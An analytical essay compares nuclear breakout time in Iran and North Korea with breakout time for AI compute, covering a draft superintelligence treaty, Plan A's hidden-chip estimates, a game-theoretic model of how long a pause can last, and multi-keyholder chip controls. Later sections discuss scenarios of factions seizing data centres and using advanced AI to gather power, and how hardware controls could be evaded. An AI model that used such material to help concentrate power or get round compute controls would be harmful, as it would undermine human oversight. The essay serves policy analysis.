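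Two months later, on 28 August, the three European governments triggered snapback by notifying the Security Council of Iran's significant non-performance, citing a stock of highly enriched uranium with no credible civilian use. They offered to postpone snapback if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for that uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the old resolutions took effect again on 28 September.

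The procedure worked almost exactly as designed, and Russia and China could not stop it. But the Europeans did not use it until more than six years after Iran's first breach, shortly before their right to do so was due to expire in October 2025. By then Iran had lost its known enrichment plants, so the sanctions could still add pressure in negotiations but could not interrupt a breakout at those plants.

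### War and deadlock in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026, after large protests in Iran and during an American military build-up. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger attack, which killed Khamenei. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) lists preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among Trump's central aims.

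A shrinking breakout time is very unlikely to have triggered the war. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and without inspections nobody had a sound basis for a new estimate. American intelligence did report that before the attack Iran had been "intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear plants. The war was preventive in a broader sense than the strikes of 2025, because it was aimed partly at what Iran might rebuild.

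The two sides agreed on a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum on 17 June. In it, Iran repeated that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. That pledge concerns intent and does not limit the centrifuges or uranium that determine breakout time. Technical talks followed in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

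On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for refusing inspections. In 2006 a similar report led to demands from the Council and then to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act. In any case, snapback had already restored the earlier sanctions.

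Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told Fox News on 24 September that his country was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that military strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, held an indirect meeting in New York that month but did not break the deadlock.

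Neither side had changed its position by the end of the year. On 19 November the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

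On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that Iran had no IAEA inspectors and that its leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He added that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged plants. Anadolu Ajansı, the Turkish state news agency, quoted him the same day as saying that Iran would enrich uranium whenever it wanted (*İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu Başkanı*).

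### A short breakout time without a dash

Iran could have made a bomb's worth of uranium in a week or two at any time from early 2022 to June 2025, and there is no evidence that it tried. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still saw no weapons programme, though they thought pressure on Khamenei to restart one had probably grown (Tollast, 2025, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*). In May, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran was "almost certainly" not producing nuclear weapons.

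This counts against the simplest fear about short breakout times, that a state will dash for a bomb as soon as it can. It fits both the view that intent matters more than capacity and the defenders' view that fear of an attack held Iran back. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Levite had a subtler worry in 2021, that Iran's leaders would use the option as leverage without exercising it, and they did. From April 2025 Iranian officials threatened to rethink their nuclear doctrine if anyone attacked their plants. The threats did not prevent the attack, and Iran did not act on them afterwards. Lieutenant General Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the House Armed Services Committee in 2026 that Khamenei had kept his ban on nuclear weapons after the June 2025 war. Khamenei's death put the ban in question. In March Araghchi said that the doctrine was unlikely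 to change, but also that the new leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, had not yet publicly stated his view.

### How long the responses took

| Warning or first step | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iran exceeds a JCPOA limit, July 2019 | European governments open the dispute procedure, January 2020 | 6 months |
| Iran exceeds a JCPOA limit, July 2019 | UN sanctions return, September 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
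| Iran first enriches to 60%, April 2021 | Israel attacks, June 2025 | 4 years 2 months |
| American estimate reaches one week, March 2022 | Israel attacks, June 2025 | 3 years 3 months |
| European governments notify the Security Council, 28 August 2025 | UN sanctions return, 28 September 2025 | 1 month |
| Israel attacks, 13 June 2025 | The United States attacks, 22 June 2025 | 9 days |

Almost all the delay came before governments decided to act, and they moved quickly once they had. American bombers followed Israel's within nine days, and the last stage of snapback took a month. Both responses would have fitted easily into a one-year breakout time, but not into one week.

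That pattern supports Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh, who expected Iran to advance in steps too small to provoke a crisis. But it is an imperfect test of their prediction, because Iran was keeping to the limits until the United States left the agreement, and European governments were reluctant to punish it for responding to American sanctions. It is impossible to know, but the coalition might have held together better if the United States had stayed and Iran had then begun to cheat.

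The one-year breakout time also went untested, because Iran never began a dash between January 2016 and mid-2019, when its breakout time was about a year, or seven to eight months on the more cautious estimate. The delays in the table were in responding to a slow build-up, and governments might have moved much faster if inspectors had found Iran producing weapons-grade uranium. Levite believed that a year would have been enough for diplomacy and that three months probably would not. The Vienna talks ran for well over a year without success, which is some evidence that a year is too short, although they aimed to restore a whole agreement rather than to stop a bomb.

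### Whether force reset the clock

In the first American assessment of the June 2025 strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they had set Iran's programme back by only a few months, while Trump said they had "completely and fully obliterated" it (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* found that American and Israeli intelligence also seemed to disagree, and suggested that differences in doctrine and risk tolerance had shaped their assessments.

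In a later, more favourable assessment, American agencies raised their estimate of the time to a finished bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months, so on this measure the strikes added about six months. The much larger war of 2026 seems to have added no further time. JNS (2026), citing Reuters, reported well into the war that the estimate had not changed since June 2025.

The likely reason is that bombs destroyed the plants more easily than the uranium. Ynet cited an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, which placed 265 to 287 kg of the 60 percent uranium at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz. Araghchi said in March 2026 that the material was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. But American agencies reportedly believed that Iranians could still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow entrance, and kept that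 entrance under constant watch.

In an account published by the Harvard Gazette (2026), Blinken said the Obama administration expected something like this when it chose to negotiate in 2013. He recalled the concern that Iran would respond to an attack by rebuilding its stock and putting it deeper underground.

The strikes did reduce Iran's known enrichment capacity. Iran had more than 20,000 installed centrifuges before June 2025 and no known working plant afterwards. Nearly eighteen months later it had not tested a weapon or, as far as anyone could tell, resumed enrichment. An estimate of nine to twelve months starts from a decision to build a bomb, so it does not shrink just because time passes without that decision. But the strikes also ended the inspections that would show whether Iran was still holding back. The JCPOA had added about ten months to breakout time by the official estimate,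 and inspectors could check that Iran was keeping to the limits that produced the increase.

### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

Opponents of the Iran deal often cited North Korea, which agreed to freeze its nuclear programme in 1994 and tested a bomb twelve years later. Its programme used plutonium, so the enrichment arithmetic does not apply, but other governments had even longer to respond.

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium at Yongbyon more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within three weeks the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

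The following spring, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, which held enough plutonium for around five bombs. The Clinton administration began to seek sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Then former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, and the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea stopped its reactor and its reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

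The fuel rods stayed in North Korea, so by the IAEA's conversion times the country spent eight years within one to three months of having enough material for several bombs. Inspectors watched the rods throughout, and North Korea did not reprocess them in that time. As with Iran, a short breakout time did not by itself cause a rush to build a bomb.

The freeze collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It said in October 2003 that it had finished reprocessing the rods, declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one on 9 October 2006.

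No government could have missed this breakout. North Korea expelled the inspectors almost four years before the test. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council did nothing. Six governments, including North Korea's, held several rounds of talks from August 2003 and agreed on a statement of principles in 2005, but the programme continued. The Council imposed broad sanctions five days after the test.

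More time would probably not have helped. The United States was about to invade Iraq, China did not want to put severe pressure on its neighbour, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. As Koch and colleagues judged, North Korea cared more about its weapons than others cared about stopping it. Critics are right that a long warning did not help governments that had already ruled out the measures that might have worked.

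The case is weaker evidence against agreements that delay a weapons program. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon during the freeze, and its first nuclear test came four years after the freeze ended. Its secret enrichment work shows that limits on known plants can leave another route to a weapon open. Acton later made the same point about Iran.

The main difference between the two cases was how much harm an attacker could expect in return. Israel and the United States attacked Iran when Iran's allies were weak, even though Israeli and American intelligence services disagreed about whether it was building a bomb. The United States did not attack North Korea while it openly prepared one. By May 2025, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency, North Korea was in its strongest strategic position in decades and could threaten American forces and allies across Northeast Asia.

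## Breakout time applied to AI compute

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, much as enriching uranium for a bomb takes thousands of centrifuges. Inspectors can count both kinds of machine, and analysts can use their number and speed to estimate how long training or enrichment would take. Some writers who want governments to slow or stop AI development have therefore asked how much breakout time their proposed limits would leave.

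### A draft agreement on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and think that building superintelligence too early could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty.

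They define breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Unlike nuclear breakout time, this includes the time needed to make the finished product, so it is closer to the estimates of how long a whole weapons project would take.

The draft limits both training and chips. It measures training in operations, which are single arithmetic steps, and chips in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second.

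| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
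| Making AI chips | No fixed level | The treaty's council may cap annual production |

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set the ban at 10^24 operations, slightly below the level of leading models in August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24. Because the threshold doesn't estimate what superintelligence would take, it is closer to the JCPOA's 3.67 percent cap on enrichment, which was also well short of what a bomb requires, than to the significant quantity.

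The next table gives their estimates of how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the ban's threshold, and how easily intelligence agencies or the police could find the chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Ease of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult below this number |
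| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The large groups of chips that are easiest to find could also be used to break the rules fastest. Even daily inspections would be too infrequent at a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, as they would be at the large enrichment plant that Walker and Goldston modelled. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring on site, and the owner must switch the chips off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are being used for. Breaking the rules with sixteen chips would take two years, so the draft does not restrict groups of that size.

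If one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, inspectors could enter the site within 24 hours of a decision by the draft treaty's council, compared with up to 24 days under the JCPOA. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering, which the draft encourages.

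#### Destroying the chips

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist may make breakout time too short, because a country that decided to ignore the treaty could use the chips it already had. If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would probably notice.

The longer breakout time depends on dismantling the factories as well as the chips. *Coming Up Short* found that removing all of Iran's centrifuges gained little time if Iran could quickly install new ones. Chips are harder to replace, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. The optional cap on production would similarly keep a country from building up chips, or the capacity to make them,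 and then leaving the treaty.

The authors nevertheless keep the chips in their draft so that people can go on using existing AI models. They think inspectors can track chips well enough that a longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing the benefits of those models. This judgement depends heavily on the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that many verification methods would face major difficulties if a country openly subverted them for years. Controls built into chips, for example, would not affect new chips the country made for itself.

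The draft also requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and to hand over or disable its large groups of chips in that time. The notice period would give a year of warning only if the country cooperated. If it expelled the inspectors and kept 100,000 chips running, it could cross the threshold for banned training that same day.

### How long a training run would take

The basic calculation divides the work by the rate at which the chips can do it, as with centrifuges:

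time = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations the training needs, N the number of chips, s the maximum speed of each chip in operations per second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 that achieves 40 percent of its maximum does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If a model needs 10^26 operations, 10,000 such chips take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

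The figure of 10^26 is only an illustration. It is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty, and no one has shown that models become dangerous at either level.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Operations needed | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
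|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 289 days | 29 days |
| A third of that, after one year | 96 days | 10 days |
| A ninth of that, after two years | 32 days | 3 days |

Two years of better algorithms therefore shorten breakout time almost as much as a tenfold increase in chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers.

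The assumed speed of the chips also matters, as the assumed performance of IR-1 centrifuges did in the argument over Iran. The treaty proposal assumes that chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and reach half their maximum speed. Each H100 then does about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the first result in the table falls from 289 days to 117.

The calculation covers one successful training run on chips that are already installed and connected. A group trying to build something new would also need time for experiments and failed runs. The result is therefore a minimum time for training with a known method, and it is little help in estimating how long superintelligence would take.

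### Plan A and the hidden chips

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published a more permissive proposal, "Plan A", on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) named Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among its six authors. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

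In Plan A, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029 and let AI advance under joint supervision. They pause development in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its chips and lets the other's inspectors audit its data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, says the project expects the two governments to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of the chips are in huge data centres, and the governments would find many of the rest through sales records.

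The remaining 1.5 percent could support a secret project, the counterpart of sneak-out. According to the plan's calculations, such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two. Another is that agreements between rivals tend to collapse. The blog post cites the JCPOA, which the United States left a little over two years after it took effect.

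Much of the estimated decade comes from the small share of chips that are hidden. Work that all of a country's chips could do in one month would take 1.5 percent of them about 67 months. But better algorithms could cancel that disadvantage. If the number of operations needed kept falling by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress or keeping it from the secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* says its authors "continue to have substantial uncertainty" about their estimates for secret projects.

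### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long a pause like Plan A's could last before one country had too little time to respond to the other's cheating. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. During the pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

Gan replaces breakout time with catch-up time, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed work. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The leader stays ahead only if it detects the follower's work within that window. Heinonen followed the same logic when he divided Iran's breakout time into detection time and action time.

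#### Why catch-up time is long at first and then falls

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speed,

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + r) ln(1 + r) / r

where r is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If r is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. Scher and colleagues thought that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which would be right if the follower kept its original speed.

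The fuller model also starts with a catch-up time of twelve months. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more capacity to close the same gap. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of pause and 5.74 months after two.

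A fixed one-year standard fails for this reason. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any secret advance within twelve months, which is just enough time at the start. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it catches up in about month 20.6. Inspectors who discover the cheating in month 22 have met the standard, but the follower is already ahead.

The JCPOA mostly avoided this problem for its first ten years because it capped Iran's centrifuges and its uranium. Gan's pause stops research but not chip purchases, much like an agreement that let Iran double its centrifuges every six months as long as they stayed switched off. In the model, catch-up time falls only because research capacity grows, so the draft treaty's production cap would address the cause directly. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling an earlier end to the pause.

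#### The condition for cooperation

Whether the two countries would keep to such a pause depends on what each expects to gain. Gan gives a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to full control over the future. The countries share that control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Gan sets the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at 90 percent if both pause, 80 percent if one advances and 60 percent if both do, and subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff for pausing and 0.8 for advancing.

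| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both race, which gives the cheat 1.0. Cheating and complying are equally attractive when the chance of detection, p, satisfies

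2.5 = 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.32. A 32 percent chance is enough because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over complying, while one who is caught loses 1.5.

This is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but Gan notes that a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

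Monitoring also has to be worth its cost. In the model, inspectors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that they do so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Each country pays 27m for it and will pay no more than 1.5, its gain from pausing over racing. This limits m to 0.0556. An agreement can therefore work only if

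0.383/w ≤ 0.0556

which means that the response window must be at least 6.89 months. Gan assumes in the main example that the leader can restart at once, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
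| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the pause, so both prefer to race, for a payoff of 1.0. Before then, cooperation is possible, but both countries still race if each expects the other to advance.

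In this example, the same limit on cost rules out high confidence of detecting a breakout. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would accept gives about a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring.

#### What the dates depend on

Gan describes the model's numbers as illustrative. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and all the national payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats.

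Gan tested many of these assumptions. The table shows how some of them change the last month in which cooperation is possible.

| Change to the main example | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
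| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The date depends on the assumed inputs, so it is not a forecast. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8, for instance, raises the required chance of detection to 50 percent and brings the last month forward to about month 11. The fall in catch-up time is more robust than the date because it assumes only that the gap stays frozen and research capacity grows.

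It is optimistic to assume that the leader can restart at once. With a catch-up time of twelve months and a required window of 6.89 months, an agreement could not work even when it began if restarting took more than about five months. European governments took six months to open the JCPOA's dispute procedure after Iran first exceeded a limit. A government might restart its own research faster than several governments could agree on a penalty, but it would first have to accept that the pause had failed.

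Gan also assumes that the follower wins something decisive as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the model's final stage first, in month 39.6. The model's date therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to harm its rival before the pause ended.

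The version most relevant to Plan A treats the rivals as equals, because the plan raises the permitted level of AI for both countries at the same time. Since neither country starts behind, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If six months' worth of progress at full speed is enough, cooperation is never possible. If it takes as much progress as a programme makes in its first twelve months at full speed, cooperation is possible until month 12.4, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

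This is a serious warning for Plan A, but it probably overestimates how fast a secret programme would advance. In Gan's model, the secret programme benefits from all the growth in a country's research capacity. Under Plan A, new chips would go to audited data centres, so a secret programme would have to rely mainly on chips the country had hidden or could divert. If the audits worked, the programme's capacity would grow much more slowly.

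Gan's catch-up time of twelve months and Plan A's figure of more than a decade also have different end points. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research contributes only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would, which is close to the share of chips that Plan A estimates a country could hide. But Gan's follower only has to reach a level the leader has already reached, and most of its early progress comes from diffusion. Plan A's secret project has to go far beyond what anyone has built.

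### Uranium and compute as measurable quantities

Analysts can measure AI chips about as well as centrifuges, and often better, because manufacturers publish chip speeds. Analysts know much less about how much computation a breakout would require.

| | Uranium | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | SWU | Operations |
| Capacity of one machine | SWU per year | Operations per second |
| Amount needed | 25 kg of uranium-235, by IAEA convention | No agreed amount |
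| Change in the work needed | Very little | Has fallen to about a third each year |
| Work already stored | Enriched uranium | Trained models |
| Steps before use | Weaponisation, usually months | Few or none |

No organisation has set a significant quantity for compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, defines a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, but its analysis does not depend on how high the threshold is. That is reasonable for a study of how to track chips, but a breakout estimate needs a specific number. Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb range from about 5 kg to 28 kg, so the choice among them can change the breakout estimate several-fold. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, even to within a factor of ten.

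The amount of work needed also changes for AI, whereas a given weapon design needs as much uranium-235 today as it did in 1945. Iran shortened its breakout time with machines and uranium that inspectors could count. A better training algorithm can shorten the time for everyone who learns of it, without any new chips. If the algorithm is secret, an inspector who counted every chip correctly could still overestimate the breakout time.

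A trained model preserves the work of training, much as enriched uranium preserves the work of enrichment. A group that starts with a capable model can skip most of the training, so the draft treaty sets a stricter limit, 10^23 operations, on further training of older models. A state can dilute or export its uranium, but governments cannot recall models that developers have already released, because anyone may have a copy. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them openly available.

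After a state has enriched enough uranium for a bomb, it still has to build the weapon, which gives other governments some more time to act. An AI developer may want to test or adjust a newly trained model, but it can run the model immediately on the chips that trained it. Other governments would therefore have to detect and stop the training before it ended.

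## Whether delay in AI compute controls would be worth having

Breakout estimates for AI compute have mostly concerned one country racing ahead of another. A faction inside a country could also seize chips, for example a head of government who refuses to leave office or a few executives at an AI company. Multi-keyholder control, a proposed safeguard against both dangers, would require several independent parties, such as governments, regulators or courts, to approve large uses of AI compute. Someone who took over a data centre would still lack the other parties' keys.

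Delay here means the time from the seizure until the seizer can use the compute without the other keyholders. A determined state could probably overcome the control eventually, so the control's value would depend on what others could do in the meantime, as with limits on enrichment.

### How several keyholders would share control

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the simple example of a computer that runs a program only after several people have entered their passwords. In a hypothetical case it describes, two institutes, each worried about the other's recklessness, grant each other some control over their AI systems. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to chips, which would start a large job only after every keyholder had signed it cryptographically. They compared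 this with permissive action links, locks that prevent any one person from unlocking a nuclear weapon alone. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller design, in which a sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor. The second processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and check that the owner was following the rules, which a group of states could set. It would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed a signed update, perhaps every three months. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly suggests building the off-switch into the chip itself and requiring several parties to agree on its use.

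In the basic version described by Aarne and Petrie (2025) in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. A majority, or even a single keyholder, could extend the existing rules, so that no one state or bloc could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a government that holds a key can keep chips it has seized running under the old rules indefinitely.

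The delay would also differ between uses. A new training run would need fresh signatures, so the seizer could not lawfully start one. Work that the keyholders had already approved could continue until the current licence ran out. To do more, the seizer would have to overcome the controls, find chips without them, or force other keyholders to sign, and the delay would last only as long as the quickest of these took.

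Nobody knows how long that would be, because nobody has built such a system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 possible hardware controls and put multi-keyholder control in the lowest category, "speculative". There was no prototype, and designers had not settled how to choose the keyholders or what should happen when one fails to answer. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that estimate, a programme that began in 2026 would have its controls in place between about 2031 and 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate for one version of the sealed-case design, which engineers could probably develop and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

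### The case for delay

Coups have usually required help from many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that highly advanced AI could let a small group seize power without that help. In its scenario, an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's newest system and gradually use it to gather power. Multi-keyholder control would restore some of the dependence on other people, since the group would need signatures from outsiders with little to gain from its success.

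Delay would also give other institutions time to act. A court could rule the seizure unlawful, and a legislature could cut off its funding or remove the leader responsible. Allies could impose sanctions, and chip suppliers could withhold spare parts and software support. Officials and engineers might be more willing to disobey after a court ruled against the seizure, but their refusal would matter much less if the seizer gained an AI system that could do their work.

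The benefit is similar between states. Aarne and Petrie point out that under binding hardware rules no state could abandon an agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A state that could make its own chips could still leave gradually by making some without the controls, but this would give others "a chance to react".

The Iranian case suggests that expiring licences have another advantage, which is that nobody has to start a procedure for them to work. Snapback restored sanctions by default, but someone still had to start it, and European governments waited six years. When licences expire, the chips stop unless enough keyholders sign, so the seizer loses use of the chips if the keyholders hesitate.

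#### Less reason to try

A long delay might also discourage an attempt, by making it less likely to succeed. Aarne and Petrie modelled this for two rival states. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1, and the value of losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Neither state gains by being the first to cheat if

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

where U is the value of winning the race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. The table gives the highest value of p at which the agreement still holds.

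| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Highest tolerable chance of winning (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 44% |

If others detect the cheating immediately and respond, p falls to about 50 percent because neither side has a head start. The agreement in the last row therefore fails however good the monitoring is. Aarne and Petrie think the first row is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to U and that the model is simplistic.

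The same formula gives a less reassuring answer for a faction. A leader who expects prison after losing office might value success at ten times the status quo. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, p would have to be below about 11 percent. A faction's chance of success could fall that low, because it faces a whole country instead of one equal rival, but only if the country's other institutions respond.

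### The case against delay

In a domestic seizure, unlike in the Iranian case, the government that has to respond may be the one breaking the rules, because a head of government commands the police and soldiers who would normally enforce a court's order. Keys held by a minister, or by judges whom the leader can replace, would add little. Sharing control can also create new dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes could give "enormous power" to each party that holds one, and that attackers might misuse a remote off-switch. Scher and colleagues concede that even their draft treaty creates some authoritarian risk, although they think the present course creates more.

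Other countries might not step in. Iklé's doubts about responses to arms control violations apply here too, and the seizing country might have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours international agreements on AI but says that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to punish quite small violations. It finds few concrete proposals for such enforcement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

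They also discuss a proposal for deterrence by sabotage, in which states would disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, using covert means or cyberattacks, and missiles only as a last resort. But AI projects may become much harder to sabotage, partly because AI could find and fix flaws in their software. Missile strikes might then be the only threat left, and few leaders of a nuclear power would lightly launch one against another. In that case, a longer delay would not make outside help much more likely.

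#### Models that already exist

Trained models are the hardest problem for the case for delay. The controls mainly slow new training, but a seized data centre may already hold a model capable enough for the seizer's purposes. The seizer would then have the model on the first day, without the months of computation it took to train.

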